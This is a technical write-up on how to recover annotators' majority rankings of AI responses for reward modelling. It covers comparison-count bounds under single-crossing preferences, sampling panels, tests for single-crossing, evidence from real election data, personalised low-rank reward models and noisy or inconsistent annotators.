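If we know the annotator order and the number of annotators is odd, we can find the majority ranking of ten responses with 22 comparisons, however large the group is. The majority ranking is the median annotator's ranking, so we only need to sort the responses by that person's preferences. Recovering every ranking in a group of 1,000 annotators takes up to 449 comparisons, but training a reward model on majority labels doesn't require the other rankings.

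No method can guarantee finding the majority ranking in fewer than 22 comparisons, because the median annotator could rank the ten responses in any order. If only the majority's favourite matters, it takes nine comparisons to find the median annotator's favourite, which is the same response.

All of this depends on knowing which annotator is in the middle. If we don't know, finding the majority ranking with certainty takes thousands of comparisons, and the way to reduce that number is to accept a small risk of error.

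### Sorting by majority vote

The majority votes of a single-crossing group with an odd number of annotators never form a cycle, even if we don't know the annotator order. We can therefore treat the whole group as one annotator and put each question to a vote. In the running example, c beats a by 3 to 2 and b beats c by 4 to 1, so b must beat a and we can skip that vote. For ten responses, at most 22 votes settle all 45 pairs.

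But each vote takes one comparison per annotator. With 1,000 annotators, 22 votes take 22,000 comparisons, more than the roughly 16,000 that recover every annotator's ranking. Stopping each vote once a response has 501 supporters reduces the total to 11,022 if all annotators agree, but a close vote still takes nearly 1,000 comparisons.

Any method needs many comparisons to be certain of the majority ranking. Suppose there are 999 annotators and every answer so far fits the ranking abcdefghij. If only 499 people have compared d and e, the other 500 might all prefer e. That profile would be single-crossing, with the 499 on the left and the 500 on the right, and its majority would prefer e to d. We therefore have to ask at least 500 people about each of the nine neighbouring pairs, which takes at least 4,500 comparisons.

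Conitzer proved a similar lower bound of (n + 1)m/4 for single-peaked preferences, or 2,500 comparisons in this case. In the proof, annotators and responses lie on one line, and everyone prefers nearer responses. These profiles are also single-crossing, so the bound applies to single-crossing preferences too. Both bounds grow in proportion to the number of annotators.

### Asking a random sample

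A random sample can avoid that growth. Neither of the two bounds below is a published theorem about annotators, but both follow in a few lines from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a random sample is likely to stray from the group it came from. Assume that every pair splits the whole group at least 60 to 40, and that we accept a 5% chance of getting any part of the ranking wrong. If we ask s randomly chosen annotators about one pair, then

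$$P(\text{the sample's majority is wrong}) \le e^{-2s(0.1)^2} = e^{-0.02s},$$

where 0.1 is the distance between 60% and an even split.

One option is to draw a fresh sample for every vote. There are at most 22 votes, so the chance that at least one gives the wrong result is at most 22e^(−0.02s). This is below 5% when s is 305, for a total of at most 22 × 305 = 6,710 comparisons.

The other option is a fixed panel, which needs fewer people because the panel's majority ranking is the ranking of its median annotator. If every pair splits the group at least 60 to 40, no crossing point lies in the middle fifth of the annotator order, so everyone there shares the majority ranking. The panel gets every pair right as long as its median annotator comes from the middle fifth.

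That fails only if more than half of the panel comes from the leftmost 40% of the group, or more than half from the rightmost 40%. Each has probability at most e^(−0.02s), so the chance of failure is at most 2e^(−0.02s), however many pairs there are. A panel of 185 brings this below 5%, and 22 votes by that panel take 4,070 comparisons.

| Method for ten responses and 1,000 annotators | Comparisons | Chance of error |
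|---|---|---|
| Order unknown, everyone votes | 22,000 | none |
| Order unknown, recover every ranking | 15,997 | none |
| Order unknown, 305 new people per vote | 6,710 | at most 5% |
| Order unknown, fixed panel of 185 | 4,070 | at most 5% |

The advantage of a fixed panel grows with the number of responses. Sorting 100 responses can take at least 525 votes. If each vote used a fresh sample, each sample would need at least 463 people, while a fixed panel would still need only 185. The panel's advantage depends on single-crossing. Without it, the fresh-sample bound still holds as long as the group has a majority ranking, but a fixed panel would need as many people as a fresh sample.

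Both bounds also assume that everyone in the group is equally likely to be chosen, and that everyone chosen answers. A call for volunteers doesn't meet these conditions. If cautious people are more likely to sign up, the panel's median shifts towards them, and a larger panel won't correct this. The bounds also hold when people are drawn without replacement, because Hoeffding's inequality covers that case too.

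### When some votes are close

The assumption that every pair splits at least 60 to 40 is strong. If the crossing points of the 45 pairs were scattered evenly along the line, about nine would fall in the middle fifth, where splits are closer than that. The number of comparisons also rises quickly as votes get closer. If the closest pair splits 55 to 45, the same calculation gives a panel of 739 and 16,258 comparisons. In a group of 1,000, we might as well recover every ranking.

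A fixed panel of 185 annotators is still useful when some pairs are close. With at least 95% probability, its median annotator comes from the middle fifth and so agrees with the majority on every pair that splits 60 to 40 or wider.

Drawing a fresh sample of annotators for each comparison can do worse than using a fixed panel. Suppose 45% of annotators have the ranking acb, 10% have abc and 45% have bac. The majority ranking is abc, but a beats b and b beats c by only 55 to 45. If one sample favoured b over a and another favoured c over b, we would conclude that the ranking is cba without ever asking about a and c, although every annotator prefers a to c. A fixed panel with an odd number of annotators can't make this mistake, because the ranking it produces is always the ranking of one of its members.

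A project won't know the splits in advance but can estimate them from the same panel. Asking each of the 185 members to sort all ten responses takes 4,070 comparisons, as many as 22 votes, and shows how the panel splits on every pair. Under single-crossing, each split is the share of people on one side of a point on the line. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the error at all such points at once. With 185 people, it gives at least a 95% chance that all 45 panel splits are within ten percentage points of the group's. If more than 60% of the panel prefers x to y, we can be fairly confident that most of the group does too.

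*Estimating the Margin of Victory of an Election using Sampling* (2015) studies a related quantity, the number of votes that must change to alter an election's winner. Its sample sizes don't depend on the number of voters either. But it shows that the estimate's error must grow in proportion to the number of voters, so a sample of fixed size can't identify a winner who leads by a handful of votes.

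### What the polling literature adds

Bhattacharyya and Dey (2015), in *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections*, ask how many randomly chosen voters we must survey to predict who would win if everyone voted. They assume the winner would change only if at least a share ε of all votes changed. For many voting rules, the number of voters needed again doesn't depend on the size of the electorate. Each voter in their model reveals a complete ranking, so surveying one voter corresponds to as many as 22 comparisons here.

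They prove that any rule that elects the majority's favourite whenever there is one needs a sample of at least order (log m)/ε². Their proof uses electorates in which every possible ranking occurs. Single-crossing rules out such electorates and removes the dependence on m, so the panel of 185 can stay the same size however large m is.

The closest published results to the panel bound are about where on a line to build a facility that everyone wants nearby. The median person's location minimizes total distance, and a planner can estimate it from a sample. *Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms* (Brânzei and Procaccia, 2014) proves that the median of a large enough random sample probably lies close to the median of the whole group, even when nobody can be chosen twice. Its constants are much looser than the panel bound's. For the sample median to land in the middle fifth with 95% probability, its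 formula requires about 30,000 people from a group of at least 300,000.

Anagnostides, Fotakis and Patsilinakos (2022), in *Sampling and Optimal Preference Elicitation in Simple Mechanisms*, work out the distribution of the sample median's position exactly. Let t run from −1 at one end of the line to 1 at the other, and let the sample have 2ρ + 1 people. In a very large group, the probability density of the sample median's position is proportional to

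$$(1 - t^2)^{\rho}.$$

The middle fifth is the range from −0.2 to 0.2. With 95 people, the formula gives a probability of about 4.8% that the median falls outside that range. A panel of 95 is therefore large enough, which reduces the number of comparisons from 4,070 to 2,090. Hoeffding's inequality also overestimates the number of people needed with fresh samples, giving 305 per vote when about 200 are enough.

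Anagnostides and colleagues also show that placing the facility a few people away from the median barely increases the total distance people travel. Choosing an annotator slightly off the median likewise does little harm in a labelling panel, because that annotator disagrees with the majority only on pairs where the vote is close.

### Choosing comparisons as the answers come in

The sampling methods above ask the same number of people about every pair, even though some results become clear after a few dozen answers. Suppose instead that we send each comparison to a new random annotator and every pair splits exactly 60 to 40. Each answer is then a noisy reading of the majority ranking that is wrong with probability 0.4. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, determine how many such comparisons it takes to sort a long list. When answers are wrong with probability p, the number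 approaches

$$\left(\frac{1}{I(p)} + \frac{1}{(1-2p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{p}}\right) m \log_2 m,$$

where I(p) = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures how much information one answer carries. For p = 0.4, the factor in brackets is about 43. With ten responses, this comes to about 1,430 comparisons, fewer than the panel of 95 needs. The formula is exact only in the limit of very long lists, so for ten responses it is just a rough guide to what a more flexible method might achieve. It doesn't require single-crossing, but it does require a majority ranking.

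*Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, by Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016), drops even that requirement. Their method repeatedly compares each response with a random opponent and stops testing a response once its place in the ranking is clear. It works for any pattern of preferences because it ranks responses by their chance of beating a random opponent, which is the Borda score in another form. In the earlier example, where three annotators rank abc and two rank bca, more comparisons would therefore only strengthen the evidence for placing b first, although the majority prefers a.

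Heckel and colleagues also prove that assuming a Bradley-Terry model reduces the number of comparisons by at most a logarithmic factor, as long as no comparison has a nearly certain result. The assumption therefore helps little, and it can lead to mistakes when it is false.

The work closest to reward modelling is *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025). Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos simulated 100 responses with hidden true values and generated comparison answers that were more reliable when the values were further apart. They measured how well each method's estimates correlated with the true values, averaging over 100 runs with budgets of 500 to 20,000 comparisons.

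The best method tested for small and medium budgets, Swiss InfoGain, is modelled on chess tournaments in which players meet opponents with similar scores. Each round favours the pairs whose results are hardest to predict. The method stopped after fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to random pairs, the usual approach in RLHF, took more than 17,500 comparisons to overtake it. Comparing every pair the same number of times and counting wins took more than 15,000, but was the most accurate method with large budgets. The drawback of Swiss InfoGain is that annotators have to work in rounds, because the answers from one round determine the next round's pairs.

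These savings may be smaller in practice. The published algorithm for the Bradley-Terry baseline stops after 20 small training steps, which is too few to reach the best fit with only about 550 comparisons. That could make the usual approach look worse than it is.

The simulation also gives every response a single true value and treats all disagreement as noise, so the majority ranking, the Borda ranking and the true ranking are the same. This means we can't use it to learn which method would find the majority ranking when annotators have lasting differences in taste.

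## Do real annotators have single-crossing preferences, and how can one check?

Preferences are probably rarely exactly single-crossing in large groups with long lists of responses. Only about 2% of the real-world elections discussed below are single-crossing, and in most of those the voters nearly all agree. Small panels with short lists are more likely to be single-crossing, sometimes by chance. Even so, the preferences of the designers studied by Zhu and colleagues are not single-crossing on at least the 6% to 15% of prompts where their majority votes form a cycle, and perhaps on many more.

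Checking whether annotators have single-crossing preferences is easy if every annotator has ranked every response, but it can be very hard if each has judged only some of the pairs, as in most preference datasets.

### Finding a line-up from complete rankings

Suppose four annotators, D1 to D4, have ranked three responses, and we don't know whether any line-up of the four is single-crossing. We make a table with a row for each ordered pair of responses and a column for each annotator. A 1 means the annotator prefers the first response in the pair to the second.

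| Preference | D1 (bca) | D2 (abc) | D3 (cba) | D4 (bac) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b over a | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a over c | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| c over a | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b over c | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| c over b | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

As Elkind and colleagues explain, the profile is single-crossing if and only if we can reorder the columns so that the 1s in every row are next to each other. Everyone except D2 prefers b to a, so D2 must be at one end. Everyone except D3 prefers b to c, so D3 must be at the other. Only D2 and D4 prefer a to c, so they must be next to each other. The only possible orders are therefore D2, D4, D1, D3 and its reverse, and both work for the remaining rows too.

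The table needs two rows per pair, even though each is the other with 0s and 1s swapped. Suppose D4's ranking were acb instead. With only the rows for a over b, a over c and b over c, the order D4, D2, D1, D3 would seem to work. But D4 and D3, at opposite ends, both prefer c to b, while the two people between them prefer b to c, so the preference switches twice. The row for c over b rules out this order. No other order works, because the six rows together require four pairs of people to be neighbours (D2 and D4, D1 and D3, D1 and D2, D3 and D4), and a line of four people has only three neighbouring pairs.

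Computer scientists call this the consecutive-ones problem and can solve it in time proportional to the size of the table, which is of order nm². Elkind and colleagues give a faster method that doesn't require building the table. Like the earlier method for rebuilding a line-up, it measures the distance between two annotators by the number of pairs on which they disagree. But it can start from any two annotators whose rankings differ. We start from D1 and D2, whose distance is two.

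We can place each further annotator by their distances to D1 and D2, who disagree with each other on two pairs. D4 disagrees with each of them on one pair. Since 1 + 1 = 2, D4 stands between them, one step from D1 towards D2. D3 disagrees with D1 on one pair and with D2 on three. Since 1 + 2 = 3, D1 stands between D3 and D2, so D3 is one step from D1 in the other direction. If we put D1 at 0, the positions are −1 for D3, 0 for D1, 1 for D4 and 2 for D2, which gives the same line as before.

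If the largest of the three distances isn't the sum of the other two, the profile can't be single-crossing. Because the method has only compared people with D1 and D2, it must also check that each person's distance from the left end of the finished line equals the previous person's distance plus the distance between the two. If D4's ranking is changed to acb, the method produces the line D3, D1, D2, D4. D2 is three steps from the left end and D4 is one step from D2, so D4 should be four steps from the left end. It is only two steps away, so the profile fails the check.

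Counting the disagreements between two rankings takes on the order of m log m steps, because a standard sorting method can count them as it sorts. Each annotator requires only a few such counts, so the total is of order nm log m. Nobody knows whether a method of order nm exists, but it would hardly matter for annotation projects, since even the full table has only 90,000 entries with 1,000 annotators and ten responses.

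### When each annotator has judged only some pairs

Missing comparisons make testing for single-crossing preferences much harder. Bredereck, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Stable Roommates with Narcissistic, Single-Peaked, and Single-Crossing Preferences*, proved that the test is NP-complete when each person ranks only some of the alternatives, even without ties. No known method solves every large case in reasonable time, and a fast one would also solve many other problems that people consider intractable.

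Their proof uses a puzzle called betweenness, which is known to be NP-hard. We must decide whether one line can meet a list of demands such as "Y must stand between X and Z". To turn the puzzle into a labelling problem, we give each demand its own three responses, a, b and c, which only X, Y and Z judge. X ranks them abc, Y bac and Z cba. Only X prefers a to b, and only Z prefers c to b, so Y must stand in the middle. Anyone who appears in several demands ranks the responses from earlier demands above those from later ones, which creates no further disagreements. A single-crossing line-up of these annotators therefore solves the puzzle, so a fast test for single-crossing would solve every such puzzle quickly.

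With complete rankings, any three annotators who rank differently either reveal which of them is in the middle or show that no single-crossing order exists. With incomplete rankings, three annotators X, Y and Z may have only one pair in common. If Y disagrees with X and Z on that pair, we learn that Y isn't between them, but not whether X or Z is in the middle. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2023) write the whole problem as a list of such exclusions in *Recovering Single-Crossing Preferences From Approval Ballots*. Finding an order that respects an arbitrary list of exclusions is also NP-hard.

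A bigger problem for many preference datasets is that they have too few labels per pair to test for single-crossing. An ordering of the annotators fails the test if their preference on some pair switches more than once along it, which can happen only if at least three people have judged that pair. With one or two labels per pair, every ordering passes whatever the annotators think, so the data are consistent with single-crossing but provide no evidence for it.

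A line-up can also pass on the recorded labels when no complete set of rankings would fit it. Suppose five annotators stand in a line and each has judged one pair. From left to right, their answers are a over b, b over c, c over a, a over b and b over c. No pair switches twice. But the person in the middle stands between two people who prefer a to b and between two who prefer b to c, so single-crossing requires that person to hold both preferences, and therefore to prefer a to c. The recorded answer is the opposite. (Moving this person to one end solves the problem here.)

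Some projects ask annotators to approve or reject each response instead of comparing pairs. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer found a polynomial-time test for whether such ballots are consistent with single-crossing rankings, assuming that each annotator prefers every response they approve to every response they reject. But approvals reveal much less than rankings. With three annotators, the ballots can fail the test only if each annotator disagrees with both others about which response in some pair is better. For annotator 1, this requires one response that only annotator 1 approves and another that only annotator 1 rejects. The same is true for the other two annotators, so the ballots can fail only if there are at least six responses. In the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, three people rated three responses per prompt, so the ballots for every prompt would pass.

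### Measuring how far a profile is from single-crossing

A profile that isn't single-crossing might still be close to it. One measure of closeness is the smallest number of annotators we must remove to make the rest single-crossing. Bredereck, Chen and Woeginger (2016) show in *Are there any nicely structured preference profiles nearby?* how to find this number in O(n³m²) steps.

Their method tries each ranking in turn as the left end of the line. For every other ranking, it lists the pairs on which that ranking disagrees with the left end. In a single-crossing line, these lists can only grow from left to right, because a pair that has switched can't switch back. The method therefore draws an arrow from one ranking to another if the second ranking's list includes everything on the first's. The rankings along any path of arrows form a single-crossing group, so the method keeps the annotators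 on the path with the most annotators.

In an example from the paper, two annotators have the ranking abc, one has bca and one has cab. If abc is the left end, the list for bca contains a–b and a–c, and the list for cab contains a–c and b–c. Neither list includes the other, so no arrow joins bca and cab. The best path includes both annotators with abc and one of the others, so we have to remove one annotator.

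The other obvious measure is the smallest number of responses we must remove to make the preferences single-crossing. Bredereck and colleagues prove that finding this number is NP-complete. For single-peaked preferences, the difficulty is reversed, so removing responses is the easy problem and removing annotators is the hard one. The result matters little for short lists of responses, because ten responses have only 1,024 subsets and a computer can run the ordinary test on all of them.

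Both measures treat a small slip and a completely different outlook alike. Counting swaps of neighbouring responses in people's rankings would be more sensitive, but Elkind and colleagues report that finding the fewest swaps that make the rankings single-crossing is NP-complete. They also describe a measure that tolerates disagreements among similar responses by merging responses that appear next to each other in everyone's ranking. The four annotators who differ in their tastes for bluntness and brevity all put the two correct responses above the two mistaken ones, so they agree completely once we merge each pair. The single-crossing width is the size of the largest block we need to merge, and we can compute it in polynomial time.

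### Evidence from sport, music and cities

In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, Boehmer and Schaar (2023) report the broadest test of single-crossing on real data. They collected 7,582 elections in 25 datasets, where an "election" is any set of rankings of the same candidates. For their main tests, they drew 500 smaller elections, each with 15 candidates and 30 voters, from each of 12 datasets. Of these 6,000 elections, 138 (2.3%) were single-crossing.

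All 138 came from one dataset, the weekly rankings of professional fighters in a weight class over a year. The candidates are fighters and each "voter" is a week. Single-crossing is unsurprising here, because the weeks are already in order. If one fighter overtakes another and stays ahead, that pair switches once. In the original weekly sequences, the average pair switched 0.82 times. The rankings also barely change, with only 6.5% of pairs (about seven of 105) switching at all in the single-crossing elections. Boehmer and Schaar call such elections "degenerate", since they pass mainly because the voters agree about nearly everything.

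Most of the other elections were far from single-crossing. The median election required removing about 20 of the 30 voters to make it single-crossing, which doesn't fit Bredereck and colleagues' suggestion that real elections usually fail because of a few "maverick" voters. Removing candidates didn't help much either. About 15% of elections became single-crossing after removing at most four of the 15 candidates, and 56% after removing at most ten. In the remaining 44%, the 30 voters weren't single-crossing on any five candidates.

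The contrast between two datasets built from Spotify charts is more relevant to annotators. In one, the voters are different days in the same country, and half of the elections became single-crossing after removing at most five songs. In the other, the voters are different countries on the same day, so the rankings reflect differences in taste instead of gradual change. Making any of these elections single-crossing required removing at least nine of the 15 songs or at least 21 of the 30 countries.

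Elections that failed the condition usually still had a candidate who beat every other by majority vote. Across all the elections, 86% had such a winner. The share was about 96% in the datasets where voters agreed most, but only 37% for rankings of cities by indicators such as health care and pollution, which tend to conflict. Such a winner doesn't guarantee a complete majority ranking, because the other candidates can still form a cycle.

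Boehmer and Schaar also tested Sen's weaker condition for ruling out cycles and found that it held in 383 elections (6.4%). In the other 94%, at least one group of three voters ranked three candidates in the circular pattern of the Condorcet cycle, but the other voters usually outweighed them. This suggests that majority votes in a labelling project may often pick a clear favourite even when the theory doesn't guarantee one.

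PrefLib, the standard public library of preference data, provides only indirect evidence. Elkind and colleagues report that it contained no single-peaked profile of complete rankings when Nicholas Mattei and Toby Walsh examined it in 2017. A single-crossing profile in which every candidate is somebody's favourite is always single-peaked, so PrefLib can't have contained any of those with complete rankings, though it might have contained other single-crossing profiles.

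None of this settles whether annotators have single-crossing preferences. Most of the voters in Boehmer and Schaar's data are weeks, laps of a race, or statistical indicators rather than people stating preferences. Boehmer and Schaar sampled the 30 voters with replacement, so the same ranking could appear several times, which makes single-crossing easier to satisfy. However, longer lists make it harder, and 15 candidates is a long list by the standards of reward modelling. A profile that isn't single-crossing on 15 responses may well be single-crossing on the four responses to a particular prompt.

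### What personalised reward models assume

Some reward models make assumptions about how annotators differ, and these assumptions can imply single-crossing or rule it out. In low-rank reward modelling, or LoRe, which Bose and colleagues proposed in 2025, each annotator has a personal reward function built from K shared ones. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, describes the method. If v₁, ..., v_K are the shared functions, called basis functions, annotator i's reward for response x is

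$$R_i(x) = w_{i1}v_1(x) + \dots + w_{iK}v_K(x).$$

The weights w are specific to the annotator. LoRe requires them to be non-negative and add up to 1.

With two basis functions, this always produces single-crossing preferences, as long as nobody is exactly indifferent. If t is annotator i's weight on v₂, the weight on v₁ is 1 − t, and

$$R_i(x) = v_1(x) + t\,[v_2(x) - v_1(x)].$$

This is the earlier one-trait formula f(x) + t g(x), so sorting annotators by t gives an annotator order. The same order works for every prompt because each annotator's weights stay the same across prompts.

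Three basis functions can produce a Condorcet cycle. Suppose v₁ gives a, b and c the values 2, 1 and 0, v₂ gives them 0, 2 and 1, and v₃ gives them 1, 0 and 2. If three annotators each put all their weight on a different function, their rankings are abc, bca and cab.

Freedman drops the requirement that weights be non-negative, so some people can dislike what others like. Two basis functions are then enough to produce a cycle. Suppose the values of (v₁, v₂) are (1, 0) for a, (0, 1) for b and (−1, −1) for c.

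| Weights on v₁ and v₂ | Reward of a | Reward of b | Reward of c | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 2 | 1 | −3 | abc |
| −3 and 2 | −3 | 2 | 1 | bca |
| 1 and −3 | 1 | −3 | 2 | cab |

However, preferences are still single-crossing with negative weights if everyone puts positive weight on the same one of the two functions. Suppose v₁ measures accuracy, which everyone values, and v₂ measures bluntness, which some people like and others dislike. Dividing each person's weights by their weight on accuracy doesn't change any ranking, and it leaves v₁(x) + t v₂(x), where t can be positive or negative.

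A model with many basis functions can also be single-crossing if the annotators' weights all lie along one straight line, so the number of basis functions matters less than how the weights are spread. Freedman's example has six basis functions, for moral concerns that psychologists measure by questionnaire: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Freedman simulates annotators from three centuries, divided into six groups. The average weight on equality rises from −1.0 for 16th-century traditionalists to 1.2 for 21st-century progressives, while the average weight on purity falls from 1.2 to −0.6. The other four groups are between these two on both weights.

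These averages fall roughly along a line from traditional to progressive. But each simulated person's weight on every concern also varies independently around the group average, with a standard deviation of 0.3. With enough responses, that variation will break single-crossing. Freedman chose these numbers by hand, so they illustrate how one trait could dominate without explaining everything, but they aren't evidence about real people.

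Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, predict each person's weights from characteristics such as age and education. The reward is xᵀΘφ, where x lists the person's characteristics as numbers, φ lists the features of a response to a prompt, and Θ is a learned matrix. If Θ has rank r, the reward is a sum of r terms, each multiplying a number that depends on the person by a number that depends on the response, so r corresponds to the number of basis functions in LoRe. With rank one, people can only have one ranking or its exact reverse, so their preferences are always single-crossing. With rank two, their preferences are single-crossing if one of the two numbers that depend on the person is positive for everyone.

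We could use low-rank models to check for single-crossing when labels are sparse, provided that the dataset records who gave each label and that people with different tastes have judged similar responses. We would fit a one-trait model, f(x) + t g(x), and a model with more basis functions to the same labels. If the larger model doesn't predict held-out labels better, a single trait explains as much of the disagreement as we can detect in the data. Freedman cites research by Shenfeld and colleagues in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate a new user's weights, so we don't need many labels from each person.

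The comparison has to use real held-out labels, not rankings computed from the fitted models. A one-trait model always produces single-crossing rankings, whatever the annotators prefer. A larger model's rankings contain errors that could break single-crossing even if the true preferences satisfied it. In Freedman's simulation, the fitted rewards ordered between 86% and 91% of response pairs correctly.

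### A direct test on small panels

Panels like those of Zhu and colleagues allow a more direct test. Each designer's choices among the four images were consistent, so each prompt has five complete rankings, and we could run the ordinary test on them.

Small panels can pass by chance, so the pass rate would mean little without a baseline. We can count the groups of rankings that can be put in a single-crossing order, and use that count to calculate how often a panel would pass if each annotator picked a ranking at random.

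| Annotators | 3 responses | 4 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94.4% | 66.3% |
| 5 | 59.1% | 12.9% |

With three annotators and three responses, a panel fails to be single-crossing only if its preferences form a Condorcet cycle, so testing such small panels would reveal almost nothing. With five annotators and four responses, 87% of random panels fail, but only 21% have a majority cycle. Counting cycles therefore misses most of the failures among random panels, and may miss many among the designers too.

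Real annotators agree more than random ones, which raises the pass rate even if no ordering of the annotators explains their disagreements. A fairer comparison would use simulated panels in which all annotators start from the same ranking and make independent errors, with the error rate set to match the number of split votes in the real data. If real panels passed clearly more often than these, that would suggest that a shared trait explains some of the disagreement.

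A stricter test is whether one line-up of annotators works across prompts. Suppose the same five people judge four responses to each of 80 prompts. Five people can stand in 60 different orders, counting an order and its reverse as one. We choose the order that fits the most pairs of responses in half of the prompts, then check how well it fits the other half.

When a vote splits 3 to 2, the pair fits the order only if the minority is the first two or last two people in the order. Two of the ten possible minorities meet this condition, so the pair has a 20% chance of fitting by luck. When a vote splits 4 to 1, the dissenter must be first or last, which has a 40% chance. If about half of all pairs split 3 to 2, as they did for the designers, the held-out prompts contain about 120 such pairs. If we treat these pairs as independent, which is only roughly right, a fit above 30% would be unlikely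 to arise by chance.

The 3 to 2 votes are also more reliable evidence than the 4 to 1 votes. If one annotator often disagrees with everybody else, perhaps out of carelessness, the best order will put that person at an end, and most of the 4 to 1 votes will fit even though no trait connects the other four. This affects the 3 to 2 votes much less. Even if the odd annotator were in every minority, each time with a random colleague, that colleague would be the neighbour in line one time in four, so the fit would rise only from 20% to 25%.

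## What can be done when the preferences are noisy or not single-crossing?

The methods for recovering rankings can fail because annotators answer inconsistently, so that someone who prefers a to b sometimes picks b, or because they answer consistently but their preferences don't fit any single line-up. Asking more questions helps with inconsistent answers, at least when the mistakes are independent. It doesn't help with a stable preference that doesn't fit the line-up, because the annotator will give the same answer again.

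### Wrong answers in a binary search

When the annotator order is known, binary search finds one crossing point among 1,000 annotators with ten answers. If each answer is wrong with probability 10%, independently of the others, all ten are right with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. One wrong answer misplaces the crossing point, because the search then discards the part of the line that contains it and never goes back. Ten responses form 45 pairs, each with its own crossing point, and we should expect to misplace about 29 of these points.

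Many of these searches land close to the right place, since a mistake in the last round matters far less than one in the first. If the true crossing point is equally likely to be anywhere, the average error is about 55 places. The search then gets about 5.5% of annotators wrong on each pair, fewer than the 10% we would get wrong by asking all 1,000 people once and believing every answer. But the search's errors come in blocks, because it puts everyone between the true and estimated crossing points on the wrong side.

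The obvious remedy is to repeat each question and take the majority answer. If we already know annotator 1's ranking, the searches take 450 questions. Asking each one 13 times takes 5,850 comparisons and makes all 450 majorities correct with probability just over 95%.

Noisy binary search is cheaper because it never rules anything out completely. It starts by treating every possible crossing point as equally likely, then asks the annotator who splits the total probability in half. With a 10% error rate, the answer multiplies the probability of each crossing point it supports by 1.8 and of each one it contradicts by 0.2. A wrong answer makes the true crossing point look unlikely, but later answers can rescue it. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, credit Burnashev and Zigangirov with showing in 1974 that the average number of questions need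 be no more than

$$\frac{1}{I(p)}\left(\log_2 n + \log_2\frac{1}{\delta} + \log_2\frac{1-p}{p}\right),$$

where p is the error rate, δ is the acceptable chance of failure and I(p) is the information in one answer, as before. For p = 0.1, I(p) is about 0.53. If we spread a 5% risk over 45 pairs, this comes to about 43 questions per pair and 1,950 in total, a third of the cost of plain repetition.

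A constant error rate is unrealistic, though. If annotators follow the one-trait formula and answer according to their own Bradley-Terry models, their answers are reliable far from a pair's crossing point and nearly random close to it. Gretta and Price study this situation, in which the chance of a given answer rises steadily along the line. They look only for a position where that chance is close to 50%, since the exact 50% point may be impossible to find and hardly matters. Their method beat plain repetition in simulations with 1,000 or more positions and a tolerance of ten percentage points.

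When answers are very noisy, every method needs many questions. If each annotator on the line picks their preferred response only 60% of the time, a search that succeeds 95% of the time needs at least about 290 questions, on average, for a single pair.

### Asking the neighbours

Both remedies assume that repeating a question produces an independent answer. But a person who misread a response may misread it again, or may remember the first answer and repeat it.

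If we know the annotator order, we can ask the person's neighbours instead. They all have the same preference unless the crossing point falls among them, and their mistakes are more likely to be independent. *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (2025) uses the same trick for sorting. The algorithm compares x with items close to y when comparing x with y again would only repeat the error.

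We can't determine the exact crossing point from neighbours' answers, because only one annotator's answer depends on whether the switch comes just before or just after that annotator. Suppose we ask all 1,000 annotators once, with a 10% error rate, and choose the crossing point that fits the most answers. A random-walk calculation shows that we would still miss the exact point at least 21% of the time, though usually by only a few positions. For the majority ranking, an error that small matters only for pairs where the vote is nearly tied.

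### Are there stable preferences to find?

So far, a wrong answer has meant a slip by someone with a definite preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that annotators often have no such preference, and either answer because the task demands it or make up their minds on the spot. They found that when the same person in PRISM rated nearly identical content twice on a 100-point scale, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, has no exact repeats, but when two prompts made the same request in different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time.

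We can't use these figures as error rates in a binary search, because they come from ratings, not comparisons. Someone who rates everything 20 points lower on a bad day may still prefer the same response.

More worryingly, the less consistent half of the annotators in PluriHarms gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, and filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Collecting more labels averages out independent errors but doesn't remove a bias in one direction. Some of the difference may be an artefact of the scale, since a person who gives 100 to everything dangerous is both strict and perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

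An annotator whose view depends on how a question is worded has no fixed place in the line, so a better search won't find one. Ghafouri and colleagues expect preferences to be stable when one response is clearly better, and unstable mainly on ambiguous or value-laden questions, which are also the ones where a majority vote matters most.

### How much damage can a few misfits do?

Now suppose that everyone answers consistently, and that removing a few annotators, k of them, leaves an odd number whose preferences are single-crossing. Call this remaining group the core. (With complete rankings, a computer can find the smallest number to remove.) The core has a majority ranking, and we can work out which parts of it still hold when the other k annotators vote too.

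If x beats y by d votes in the core, then at worst all k outsiders prefer y, which leaves x ahead by d − k. Every pair whose margin in the core exceeds k therefore keeps its direction. The core's majorities contain no cycle, so any cycle in the full group must include a pair that the outsiders reversed, and that pair's margin in the core is less than k.

With 101 annotators and k = 6, the core has 95. If the core splits 51 to 44, the other six annotators can't reverse the majority, because even if they all vote with the losing side, the result is 51 to 50. But if the core splits 50 to 45, those six votes can give the other response a 51 to 50 win. Such a reversal can produce a cycle, as in the following case.

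| Annotators | Ranking | a or b | b or c | a or c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 in the core | abc | a | b | a |
| 10 in the core | bca | b | b | c |
| 35 in the core | cba | b | c | c |
| Core majority | abc | a, 50 to 45 | b, 60 to 35 | a, 50 to 45 |
| 6 outsiders | cab | a | c | c |
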